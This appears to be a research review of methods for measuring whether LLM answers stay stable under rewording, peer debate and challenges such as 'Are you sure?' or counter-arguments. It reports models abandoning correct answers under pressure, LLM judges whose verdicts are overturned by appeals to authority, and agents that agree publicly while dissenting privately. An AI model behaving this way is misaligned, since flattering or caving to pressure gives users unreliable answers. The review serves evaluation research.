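These rough figures suggest that rewriting the prompt had little or no effect on Opus 5 beyond chance, but the order of the options and the way the payments appeared probably mattered. One of the added sentences says that a financial adviser will review the choice. That might be a good reason to choose more cautiously, so not every change in that row is clearly irrelevant.

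The other three models in this comparison (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6) gave nearly the same answers however the question was changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models simply calculate the average payoff, which is the same under every phrasing. If so, their stability may not carry over to questions that can't be answered with a formula.

For numerical violations, Potash separates a steady contradiction from noise by asking some questions in three wordings:

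persistent violation² = average of (mean violation per question)² − (variance between wordings) / 3

The second term removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's persistent violation was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging more answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. Each wording ran only once, so the noise term combines the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. Separating them would take several runs of each wording.

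### Flip rate by strength of change

An agent that answers B to every question passes every invariance test. To catch this, a study also needs changes that should alter the answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, propose reporting the flip rate separately for each strength of change:

FR(s) = changes of strength s that flip the answer / all changes of strength s

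Strength runs from 0 to 3. A change of strength 0, such as a paraphrase, gives no reason to answer differently. At strength 1 the meaning shifts slightly, at strength 2 the original answer loses support, and at strength 3 the new question clearly supports another of the options. A good agent has a low FR(0) and a high FR(3), and the difference between them conveniently summarizes both. For Llama-3-8B on a set of school science questions, FR(3) was 84% and FR(0) was roughly 15%. Across the four small models tested, FR(0) for altered questions was often above 20%. Also measuring FR on identical text would show how much of that is baseline variation.

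Le and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate the strength of each change, giving it the question, the original reasoning and the same criteria as a human annotator. Its ratings correlated with the annotator's at about 0.89. A standard measure of distance in meaning between the two texts had a correlation close to zero, because a large change may be irrelevant to the question while a single altered word can reverse the answer. Using a model as the rater doesn't require an answer key, but the model has to work out which option the new question supports, and its mistakes on hard questions will affect the flip rates.

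Golsefid defines strength differently, for most kinds of change as the share of the text that differs from the original. The two definitions are compatible, since a researcher could subdivide the changes of strength 0 by how much text they alter. Golsefid also had to measure each variant after writing it, because a model asked for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one.

The experiment applied seven kinds of change, most of them at five levels of severity, to 100 grade-school math problems, and recorded the level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting value. The stronger models handled rewording and formatting changes well, but all four fell below the threshold when the prompt included conflicting instructions. Calculating these scores requires known correct answers. Without them, a researcher could plot how often the agent keeps its original answer at each level,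 though any changes that corrected a mistake would also lower that rate.

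## Measuring the effect of other agents without a self-reflection condition

Suppose three agents discuss whether the European Union handled the coronavirus outbreak well, and one of them ends with a different answer than it started with. Without a correct answer or a self-reflection control, a researcher can still record what each agent says and answers at every step, and look for a comparison that partly replaces the missing control.

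### Five measurements of the same debate

Qian took this approach with 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. Committees of two or three members debated each question, with three line-ups:

- three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (same model)
- GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol (same family)
- GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling (mixed family)

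Every member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph of reasons. The members then took turns replying to one another, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. Qian assigned each turn a tone in advance. Friendly turns came with an instruction to look for common ground, hostile turns came with an instruction to stress-test every position, and neutral turns had no extra instruction.

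On each turn, the member produced a single output containing a reply, a label for how far it agreed with the message it was answering, its current option and its current position. The other members saw only the reply. Qian took five measurements from these records.

| Measurement | Method |
|---|---|
| Reported agreement | The member's own label, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" |
| Agreement in the text | Gemini 3.8 Flash rates the reply without seeing the label or the tone |
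| Change at each turn | The member's option and position, compared with its previous ones |
| Strength of the position | The probabilities the model gives to the options, and to ratings of its earlier position |
| Change over the debate | The member's first option and position, compared with its last |

The agreement label records whether an agent agrees with its peer's message, not with the survey statement. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both began by completely disagreeing that university matters more for boys than for girls. On a hostile turn, Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons but still reported strong agreement. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its reasons, but kept its option. Counting the criticisms would have wrongly suggested that the agents disagreed on the answer, when they gave the same one throughout.

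### Tone changed the replies much more than the answers

The table shows the results for two-member debates.

| | Same model | Same family | Mixed family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies reporting strong agreement, friendly tone | 92.3% | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| Replies reporting strong agreement, hostile tone | 16.7% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| Turns on which the member switched options | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Last option differs from the first | 5.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

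With the three-member debates included, members strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under a friendly tone and in 9.5% to 19.3% under a hostile one. Results under a neutral tone were close to those under a friendly one, so these committees mostly agree by default. Even hostile members usually reported qualified agreement or qualified disagreement, and only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement.

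The labels broadly match the text. Gemini gave the same rating as the member in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies, although it rated about a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement. Qian checked 50 of Gemini's ratings by hand and agreed with 43.

Between 92.2% and 96.6% of members' final options matched their first, and the longer three-member debates produced no more change than the debates between pairs. A researcher who treated expressed disagreement as a sign of influence would wrongly conclude that hostile debates had a large effect.

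Many of the switches happened when a member conceded. If a peer had leaned toward disagreement and the member then reported strong agreement with that pushback, the member switched options every time in same-model and same-family pairs, and 55% of the time in mixed pairs. These turns make up less than 3% of the same-model and same-family turns that Qian examined, but more than half of the switches. The prompt partly explains this link. It required the option to be consistent with the reply, so a member that had just written that its peer was right could hardly keep its old answer.

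A switch between answer options can also overstate how much a model's view changed. Qian published one concession, drawn at random from 11 in the mixed pairs. In it, Terra first called homosexuality "not a moral issue", then switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling argued that the survey question is ordinarily about people and their relationships, not orientation in the abstract. Terra had opposed condemnation all along and mainly changed how it read the options.

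### Taking the answer from the same output as the reply

The re-asking experiment by Hao and colleagues showed that a request to reconsider can itself change answers. Qian's first substitute for the control avoids this extra request by having the member state its option in the same output as its reply.

This removes one cause of flips but not chance. Each turn is a new output, and Qian ran it only once. Qian also didn't include a condition in which a member took its next turn without a message from a peer. The switch rates of 4.1% to 5.2% therefore combine peer influence and baseline variation in unknown proportions. When the peer and the member both reported strong agreement, the member switched on at most 0.6% of turns, which suggests that chance plays a small part. But members' answers are probably most stable on the questions where they agree, so chance may cause more switches on other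 questions.

The prompt also told members not to change their position merely because they had to report it. This precaution is reasonable but probably lowers the flip rate, so Qian's rates aren't comparable with those from studies that tell agents to reconsider.

Anchoring may matter more than either. Members could see their own first answer throughout the debate, and Qian's probability readings suggest how much this stabilized their answers. Qwen gave the option it had chosen an average probability of 45.9% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when it also contained Qwen's answer and its peer's contributions. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase mainly to the member having stated an answer. Unlike the debates, these readings were taken with the models' reasoning switched off, so the low starting figures may overstate the uncertainty.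 Even so, independent reruns of the survey questions might well have produced far more flips than the debates did. The high share of unchanged answers shows that members rarely abandon an answer they can see they gave, but not that they would give the same answer in a new conversation.

### Comparing an argument with filler

Qian's second substitute requires access to a model's output probabilities, so it covers only Qwen and Inkling in the mixed pairs. Before a turn, Qian separately asked the model for a single-letter answer, with reasoning turned off, and kept that answer out of the debate.

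One version of the request asks the model to choose among the survey options:

change in option probability = p(c, now) − p(c, previous turn)

Here c is the option the member chose at its previous turn, and p is the probability the model assigns to c just before that turn and just before the current one. If p was 92% before the previous turn and is 95% now, the change is +3 percentage points. The two inputs differ by everything said in between, so the change measures drift over the debate rather than the effect of one message.

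The other version isolates the latest message. Qian prepared two inputs that were identical except that one contained the peer's actual reply, while the other contained a dull sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated to about the same length. Both then showed the member the position it had written earlier and asked it to rate that text from A (completely disagree) to G (completely agree). With the letters numbered 1 to 7, the average rating and the effect of the argument are

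μ = sum of k × p(k), for k = 1 to 7

change in endorsement = μ(argument) − μ(filler)

Suppose that after the filler, the model gives a probability of 80% to G and 20% to F, for an average of 6.8. After the argument, it gives 20% to G, 60% to F and 20% to E, for an average of 6.0. The change is −0.8, which is most of the one-point step from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". The member still agrees with its position and may still be almost certain to choose the same option.

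Qwen's results followed this pattern. When the peer and Qwen's own reply had both leaned toward disagreement, Qwen's average endorsement was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Across all pushback, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, but in only 1 of 87 when the peer had strongly agreed. Inkling's endorsement hardly changed. Neither model became much less likely to choose its option after pushback. The probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling.

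The filler input comes close to a self-reflection control because the member sees its earlier position, receives no substantive new message, and rates the position again. The measure uses probabilities instead of one sampled letter, which largely avoids chance variation in the rating. The peer's argument is still a single sample, and another sample might have been more or less persuasive.

The filler matches the argument's length but not its subject, and it is less like a real debate message than the passages in the noise control described earlier. In Qian's data, Qwen's endorsement was about the same after strongly agreeing replies, which were also coherent and relevant, as after the filler (6.86 against 6.84). This suggests that relevant text alone doesn't lower the rating, but the check is only partial because the agreeing replies came from other turns and often from less contentious questions.

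Two limits are harder to check. First, earlier messages from the peer stay in both inputs, so the comparison misses any influence that has built up over previous turns. Second, a model that reasons before it answers might respond differently from one that must give a letter immediately. A researcher could address the second problem by running the whole turn with reasoning enabled, several times with the argument and several times with filler, and comparing how often the option changes. That would be roughly equivalent to a self-reflection control and take at least as much compute.

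### Forcing a member to disagree

Members that mostly agree give one another little reason to change, so Qian also tested forced disagreement. In 300 cases from the mixed pairs, Qian returned to an existing debate and privately told one member to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member, the recipient, then replied as usual, without any such instruction.

| Recipient's response | Original debate | Forced opposition |
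|---|---|---|
| Reports strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Reports leaning disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Switches options | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Main conclusion changes, according to Gemini | 5.0% | 6.7% |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the study. The recipient has the same history and sees its own earlier answer in both versions, so anchoring and ordinary variation should affect both about equally. The two versions differ by 1.3 points in option switches. If the 300 cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so a modest effect is still possible.

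The probability readings show a small effect. Forced opposition lowered the probability of the recipient's option by about 7 points for Qwen and 5 for Inkling, relative to the original debates. Because these probabilities started close to 1, a drop of this size rarely flips the answer. Forced opposition also made Qwen's endorsement of its earlier position fall by 1.23 points, compared with 0.50 in the original debates.

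However, the recipient heard from a peer in both versions, so the experiment measures the effect of adding opposition to an ordinary discussion and can't show how discussion compares with thinking alone. Keeping an answer also isn't necessarily a fault, because some challengers had to attack a conclusion they agreed with and may not have had a good argument against it. Qian suggests that members rarely persuade one another because they work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, and that giving them different information or tools would have more effect than making them argue. The study didn't test either idea.

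### Private answers before and after discussion

Since a member's option had to be consistent with its reply, Qian's method can't detect an agent that gives in publicly but would answer differently in private. This limitation matters because four of six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tended to conform more when votes were public. *Silent Dissent* (2026) also warns that a count of converted agents combines those that were persuaded with those that merely went along.

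In an early design, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*) asked each agent for a private answer before and after the discussion. Each group had five GPT-3.5 agents playing people of different nationalities, and the questions came from the same survey collection as Qian's.

A before-and-after comparison captures every cause of change, including chance, and their results suggest that chance was a large one. In groups where all five agents had given the same first answer, 29% of agents gave a different private answer after the debate, even though no agent had started with a different view to spread. In groups where one agent had disagreed with the other four, 53% of the dissenters changed their answer. Most of this 24-point difference probably reflects less stable answers to questions that divide a group, rather than pressure from the majority,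 because 46% of the majority in those groups also changed, with only one dissenter to persuade them.

Two details of the method may have added to the changes in agents' answers. Baltaji and colleagues kept only agents whose first answer fitted the survey results for their assigned country, so a second answer was more likely to move away from the first. Also, only the second request included an instruction to think step by step.

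They report one useful measure that requires neither known correct answers nor a control: the share of private answers after a discussion that the agent had not given at the start and that nobody had stated during the discussion. This share was 15.6% after a debate and 8.9% when the instructions called for collaboration instead. The agents can't have adopted these answers from their peers, although the discussion may have prompted the changes in some other way. The share also understates how much answers vary by chance, because a random change will sometimes land on an answer that a peer has given.

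Later designs collect the public and private answers closer together in time. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave the agent the same input twice in each round, once for its public statement and once for a private answer that, according to the prompt, nobody else would see. They don't claim that the private answer is what the model believes. The two answers came from separate calls at a temperature of 0.7, so they will sometimes differ by chance, and the analysis may count these differences as withheld dissent. Asking for the private answer twice would show how often answers differ by chance.

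Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, also collected private answers every round, in groups where planted agents argued for a false claim. They ran the same discussions without the planted agents, which shows how many agents would have reached the false answer anyway. In a follow-up, they explicitly asked agents for their own views, in case the original question had prompted summaries of the discussion instead.

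Assigning opinions to agents creates a further problem, because an agent that seems to yield to its peers may be drifting back to the underlying model's usual answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents started with an assigned yes or no answer to ethical and news questions, and their stances converged as they talked. The final majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of question and who could talk to whom. Asking the model directly, outside any discussion, helps check for this drift and takes little compute.

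Wan and colleagues also ran agents through the same number of rounds without communication, to measure how many important facts their answers lost. On news questions, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of these facts without communication and 67.8% with it. Without this comparison, readers could have attributed the whole 67.8% loss to communication.

### Scoring the path of stated positions

Pitre and colleagues designed scores for researchers who have only the transcripts and so can't ask agents for private answers or replace messages with filler. Their agents played city-planning stakeholders or politicians, and in each of up to five rounds they gave a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) with an explanation. A language model judge rated from 0 to 1 how well each message justified its stance in light of the discussion so far.

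**Engagement** is the average size of agents' stance changes, weighted by that quality rating:

engagement = average of (quality × |new stance − old stance|)

**Responsiveness** measures how often an agent moves closer to the other agents' average stance from the previous round, again weighted by quality.

**Balance** measures whether a group converges gradually. It uses the spread (standard deviation) of the stances in each of T rounds:

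balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2))

A reversal is a switch between narrowing and widening disagreement.

If an agent moves from 2 to 1 with a justification rated 0.8, that step contributes 0.8 to engagement. If its peers' stances averaged 0, the step also counts as responsive. A group whose spread falls from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 has a balance of 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67, while a group whose spread falls from 1.6 to 0.4 in a single round scores about 0. A group in which nobody moves scores 1, because a small constant in the denominator makes the ratio zero. Balance is therefore hard to interpret without engagement.

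A fourth score measures whether influence is shared evenly or concentrated in one agent. To test the scores, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. Stubborn agents reduced engagement by 81%, agents that ignored one another reduced responsiveness by 79%, and agents that settled early on one view reduced balance by 76%.

They then compared the scores with human preferences and with correctness on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. For the preferences, annotators read pairs of debates and chose the one with the better discussion. The table shows how often each measure matched the annotators' choice (50% is chance) and its rank correlation with a correct final answer. The ranges cover three older models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and mixed groups.

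| Measure | Matches human preference | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 51–57% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Overall score from a model judge | 56–63% | 0.35–0.39 |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 67–73% | 0.47–0.52 |
| Balance | 64–73% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Average of the process scores | 70–75% | 0.52–0.57 |

The process scores matched human preferences better than consensus or a single overall judgment did. With only 60 pairs of debates for each topic, an individual figure near 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the pattern is the same for both topics and every group of models. The match is partly expected, because annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the qualities the scores were built to measure.

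When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. This gap may partly reflect how the scores are defined, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless somebody changes their answer, and two of the scores rise directly with such changes. Accuracy also leveled off or fell at the highest scores, so more answer changes aren't always better.

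All of this depends heavily on the model judge. In the misbehavior tests, engagement fell by 58% for agents that flip back and forth without good reason, even though frequent movement should raise it. This is presumably because the judge rated their explanations poorly. On questions with a correct answer, a capable judge may also rate an explanation highly because it recognizes the answer as right. Some of the correlation with correctness would then reflect the judge's knowledge, which doesn't help with questions that have no right answer.

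Engagement also gives higher scores to agents that change their answers, so Qian's committees, which nearly always kept theirs, would score close to zero. The agents in the two studies behaved differently partly because Pitre and colleagues told agents to work toward a shared stance, while Qian told the committees not to change their answers without cause.

Most importantly, responsiveness can't distinguish peer influence from chance. An agent at 2 whose peers average 0 can change to 1, 0, −1 or −2, and the first three all bring it closer to the group. An agent that picked a new stance at random would therefore look responsive three times out of four. The quality weighting doesn't solve this, because a model can write a good justification for a stance it reached by chance.

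A researcher can estimate this chance level from the transcripts alone by matching each agent's stances with those of peers from a different debate on the same question and recalculating responsiveness. Those peers never exchanged a message with the agent, so they can't have influenced it. If the score with the real peers is no higher than this chance level, the transcripts provide no evidence that the agents responded to one another.

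## Testing whether an answer survives doubt and counter-argument

In a group discussion, a single message to an agent may combine doubt, contradiction and argument. A researcher testing one agent alone can apply them separately, in a series of increasingly strong follow-ups to its first answer.

| Follow-up | What it adds to the one above |
|---|---|
| The same question in a new conversation | (Baseline variation only) |
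| "Answer again" | Sight of the earlier answer and a second request |
| "Are you sure?" | A hint of doubt |
| "You are wrong" | A claim that the answer is wrong, without reasons |
| A reasoned case for another answer | A specific alternative and reasons to prefer it |

The flip rate after one follow-up means little without the rates after milder ones. If 20% of answers change after "Are you sure?", the doubt may have caused nearly all of those changes or almost none, depending on whether a neutral request changes 1% of answers or 19%. The neutral request needs careful wording, since GPT-4o changed about twice as many answers when told to "reconsider" as when told to "answer again". Each follow-up should also have its own conversation, starting from the same first answer, because otherwise the response partly reflects the earlier follow-ups.

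### Model judges that repeat their verdicts but don't defend them

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judges, kept their verdicts under increasing pressure. Each judge compared 100 pairs of chatbot responses, giving 200 verdicts. Repeating the identical prompt changed two verdicts (1.0%), and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever response the judge had rejected, by expressing doubt about the verdict, saying that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons. These challenges changed 49% of verdicts overall, and the appeal to experts changed 74%.

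Without the two lower rungs, chance or the second request could explain much of the 49%. Both judges ran at temperature 0, which hides most random variation, so the 1.0% probably understates how often their verdicts would change in ordinary use. But the challenges also ran at temperature 0, so the comparison is fair.

In this test, every challenge favored the response the judge had rejected. Because there were only two responses, a judge that changed its verdict for any reason appeared to obey the challenger. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second, counterbalanced test, in which they chose the favored response without regard to the verdict. About half of the challenges now supported the response the judge had already picked, and only 19.4% of verdicts changed.

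The counterbalanced test separates two weaknesses. A verdict is reversible if a challenge can overturn it, and steerable if the challenger can choose the outcome. Dutta and Moharir measure steering as

steering = share choosing the favored response after the challenge − share choosing it after a neutral request

The two shares were 49.4% and 51.3%, so steering was slightly negative, at about −2 points. The challenges made the judges' verdicts less stable but did not shift them toward the favored response.

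If a neutral request changed no verdicts in this test either, these figures imply that about 9% of all challenges moved a verdict toward the favored response and 11% moved one away from it. Oddly, the judges would then have given up a larger share of the verdicts that the challenge supported (roughly 21%) than of those it opposed (roughly 18%). One possible reason is that the appeal to authority mentions experts who disagree, and a judge may take this as a cue to switch even when those experts supposedly prefer its own choice.

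This is hard to reconcile with the first test, in which opposing challenges overturned 49% of verdicts. If the only difference were that half of the challenges now agreed with the judge, the flip rate should have fallen to about 24%, with nearly all flips toward the favored response. The two tests probably differed in other ways, since the judges' initial agreement with human preferences was 67% in one and 63.7% in the other. The 49% is best read as a measure of how often a determined challenger can overturn verdicts, not how often ordinary follow-up questions would.

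Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, so Dutta and Moharir could also check which verdicts changed in the first test. The judges flipped 45% of the verdicts that matched the human preference and 54% of those that didn't. Because 68% of the verdicts had matched to begin with, 64% of the flips still moved away from the human preference. Flipping verdicts at random would have been only slightly worse, with 68% of the flips moving away from it.

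Initial disagreement between the two judges was a useful sign that a verdict might change when challenged, and checking for it required no labels. Challenges changed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed. The judges' stated confidence was much less useful because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100.

Dutta and Moharir also applied the three challenges one after another to 59 verdicts. Six differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 23 after the appeal to experts, and only 11 after the reasoned argument, so at least 12 had reverted. Checking only after the last challenge would have missed more than half of the verdicts that had changed.

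### What labels add to "Are you sure?"

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested the middle of the ladder on 200 math and reasoning questions with known answers. It followed each first answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": corrected / spoiled | Correct after | "You are wrong!": corrected / spoiled | Correct after |
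|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 132 | 11 / 93 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 67 | 11 / 30 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 174 | 11 / 14 | 166 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 79 | 18 / 14 | 77 |

Sonnet's accuracy barely changed after it was asked "Are you sure?", although it changed at least 19 answers. GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy but lost half of its correct answers. Without known correct answers, a researcher could see that GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often, but not that the great majority of its changes were harmful, while Sonnet's corrections and new errors roughly balanced.

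Even with the labels, Sonnet's result is ambiguous because the study lacks the two lowest rungs. On a plain repeat, corrections and new errors should be about equally common, since both answers come from the same process and their order is arbitrary. We would therefore expect something like Sonnet's ten corrections and nine new errors if "Are you sure?" only prompted another attempt. Another attempt alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's six corrections and 72 new errors. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that GPT-5.2 treats doubt as a sign that its answer was wrong.

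The two models also respond in opposite ways to a more forceful challenge. Sonnet abandoned 7% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 71% after "You are wrong!", while GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% after the first and 23% after the second. It therefore isn't safe to test one challenge and assume that gentler ones would change fewer answers.

Sonnet corrected almost the same number of wrong answers under both challenges, while the number of correct answers it changed to wrong ones rose tenfold. Telling a model that its answer is wrong is enough to make it change the answer, but not enough for it to find the right one. Sonnet may therefore have changed many wrong answers to other wrong answers, which Saadat and Nemzer don't count.

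Saadat and Nemzer's summary score doesn't separate corrections from new errors. It gives two points if both answers are correct, one if only one is and none if neither is, then divides the total by four. The points add up to the number of correct answers before the challenge plus the number after it. The score is therefore the average of the two accuracies, although they describe it as reflecting the full pattern of changes. Sonnet made ten corrections and nine new errors, but it would have scored the same with one correction and no new errors.

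### Arguing for a different answer

Telling an agent "You are wrong" applies social pressure but gives no reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to give reasons without social pressure. They took 2,052 multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU and told each of seven models to write an argument for every wrong option. In a new conversation, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then received one of these arguments, introduced only as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", and answered again.

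On average over arguments of one to ten sentences, the models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers.

| Model | Anonymous argument | Told that it wrote the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

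The second column of figures shows that a model yields more readily to the same argument when it is presented as the model's own. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the identity of the challenged model explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, and that of the arguing model only 12%. Averaged over models, flip rates also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes, where a plausible case for another option is presumably easier to write.

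All the models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning turned off, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before replying. The experiment also didn't test milder prompts, and some of the models might have changed a number of these answers after a neutral request or any text of the same length. A good control would be an argument for the answer the model had already given, because an agent that changes its answer after reading support for it isn't responding to the argument.

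Nikeghbal and colleagues also built a harder set of challenges by choosing, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models. This raised flip rates by up to 23.6 points. However, they measured this on the same seven models they had used to select the arguments, so some of the increase was guaranteed.

The protocol depends on known correct answers because it uses only questions the model first answered correctly. Every change of answer is therefore an error, and a model that ignored all arguments would get a perfect score. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a good argument can correct a wrong answer.

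### Repeated questioning as a Markov chain

Users can also challenge an answer more than once. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated the same follow-up prompt nine times after each question. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy started at about 41% and fell as low as 30% with "Think again", 36% with "Are you sure?" and 29% with "You are wrong".

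He and colleagues describe this decline with a Markov chain, a model of a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the agent moves from a wrong answer to a correct one at the repair rate R, and from a correct answer to a wrong one at the spoiling rate H. As in the theory of self-correction described earlier, accuracy settles at R / (R + H) if both rates stay fixed. They estimated the rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again" on MathQA, the predicted accuracy of the tenth answer was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini.

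The chain can also explain why accuracy sometimes rises, since accuracy that starts below its long-run level will rise toward it. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points with each of the three prompts. As He and colleagues note, random guessing could produce the same effect, so a rise after repeated questioning doesn't prove that the model is finding its mistakes.

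This approach makes three assumptions that are probably false for most agents:

- The agent's history doesn't matter. An answer that has survived eight challenges is as likely to change at the ninth as one that the agent adopted a moment ago.
- The rates stay the same from round to round.
- All questions share the same rates.

The last assumption can distort the long-run figure badly. Suppose an agent always answers half of the questions correctly. On the other half, it starts at 40% correct, and in each round it changes 40% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 10% of its wrong ones. Its overall accuracy will settle at 60%. But a chain fitted to the first round of all the questions together predicts 47%, which is impossible because half of the answers are always correct. Fitting the chain to later rounds as well reduces the error.

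The long-run figures also go far beyond the data. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the chain gives a final accuracy of 25.8%, although accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the experiment. At the observed rate of decline, accuracy would take dozens more rounds to approach 25.8%, and few users would ask "Are you sure?" that many times.

As a control, He and colleagues repeated 500 questions nine times without any of the three prompts. Gemini's accuracy varied by at most 2.8 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain a 10-point drop. However, they compared only accuracy, and counting flips would have been a stricter check.

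Estimating R and H requires labels. For survey questions without correct answers, He and colleagues treated the model's first answer as the "correct" one. The two rates then describe how often the model leaves its first answer and how often it returns to it, and the limit is the share of later rounds in which it gives that answer. This is a reasonable measure of stability without labels, but it does not measure accuracy. If a question has a few fixed options, a researcher could instead give each option its own state, which would also show which answers the model switches to.

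### Predicting which answers will move

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tries to predict which answers a model will change when challenged, using the model's internal activations rather than running the challenge first. The researchers reason that a model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", yet also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The Oslo belief would then be more fragile, even though the two beliefs look equally strong when tested separately.

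They calculate the stability of a belief in four steps:

1. A classifier reads the model's activations for a statement and estimates the probability that the model treats it as true, false or neither. Statements for which "true" is the most likely result count as beliefs.
2. The lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs becomes the threshold, t.
3. For a belief P and another statement x that the model doesn't reject, the model reads "Given x, P", and a second classifier estimates the probability of "true" for this combined statement.
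4. The researchers repeat step 3 for every such x and calculate

stability of P = statements x that keep the probability above t / all statements x tested

If 400 of 500 statements keep P above the threshold, its stability is 0.8. The classifiers must be trained on labeled statements, but can then score unlabeled ones. The method also requires access to activations, so it works only on models whose weights are available.

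Dies and colleagues tested 12 such models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. To check whether stability adds information beyond ordinary confidence, they paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability of being true when the model read them alone. They made as many pairs as possible while keeping the total difference in probability as small as possible, and used each belief only once. They identified the more stable belief in each pair only after the matching was done.

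Both beliefs in a pair then faced the same three expressions of doubt in the same order, such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" The outcome was how much the model's support for its first true-or-false answer moved at each step:

movement = average of |support after the challenge − support before it|

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. It was entirely below zero in one and included zero in the other 24. The difference was typically small, at 1 to 3 percentage points of movement per challenge. Movement includes both increases and decreases in support, so a belief can move a lot without ever flipping.

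It also isn't clear how much this measure reflects relations between beliefs. Most pairs of statements about city locations are about different cities, so x is usually irrelevant to P. A low score may therefore often mean that an irrelevant sentence disturbed the classifier's reading, which is closer to failing a test with irrelevant details than to revealing a contradiction. Weighting related statements more heavily would help separate these two cases.

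### Telling firmness from stubbornness

Dies and colleagues note that a wrong belief that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable. A change of answer is also not always a weakness. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied spontaneous and prompted changes in more than a million pieces of model reasoning. Spontaneous changes of approach, often marked by words such as "wait", usually accompanied failure. On math problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the right answer in 14.4% of attempts with such a change and 32.7% of attempts without one. Part of this gap arises because the model changes course more often on hard problems, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

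The model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when it was told to reconsider after a complete attempt. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 correct answers to wrong ones. Plain reruns would produce roughly equal numbers of each, so the request did more than give the model another chance. Even so, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about the same share of its correct ones, so a change was poor evidence that the original answer was wrong.

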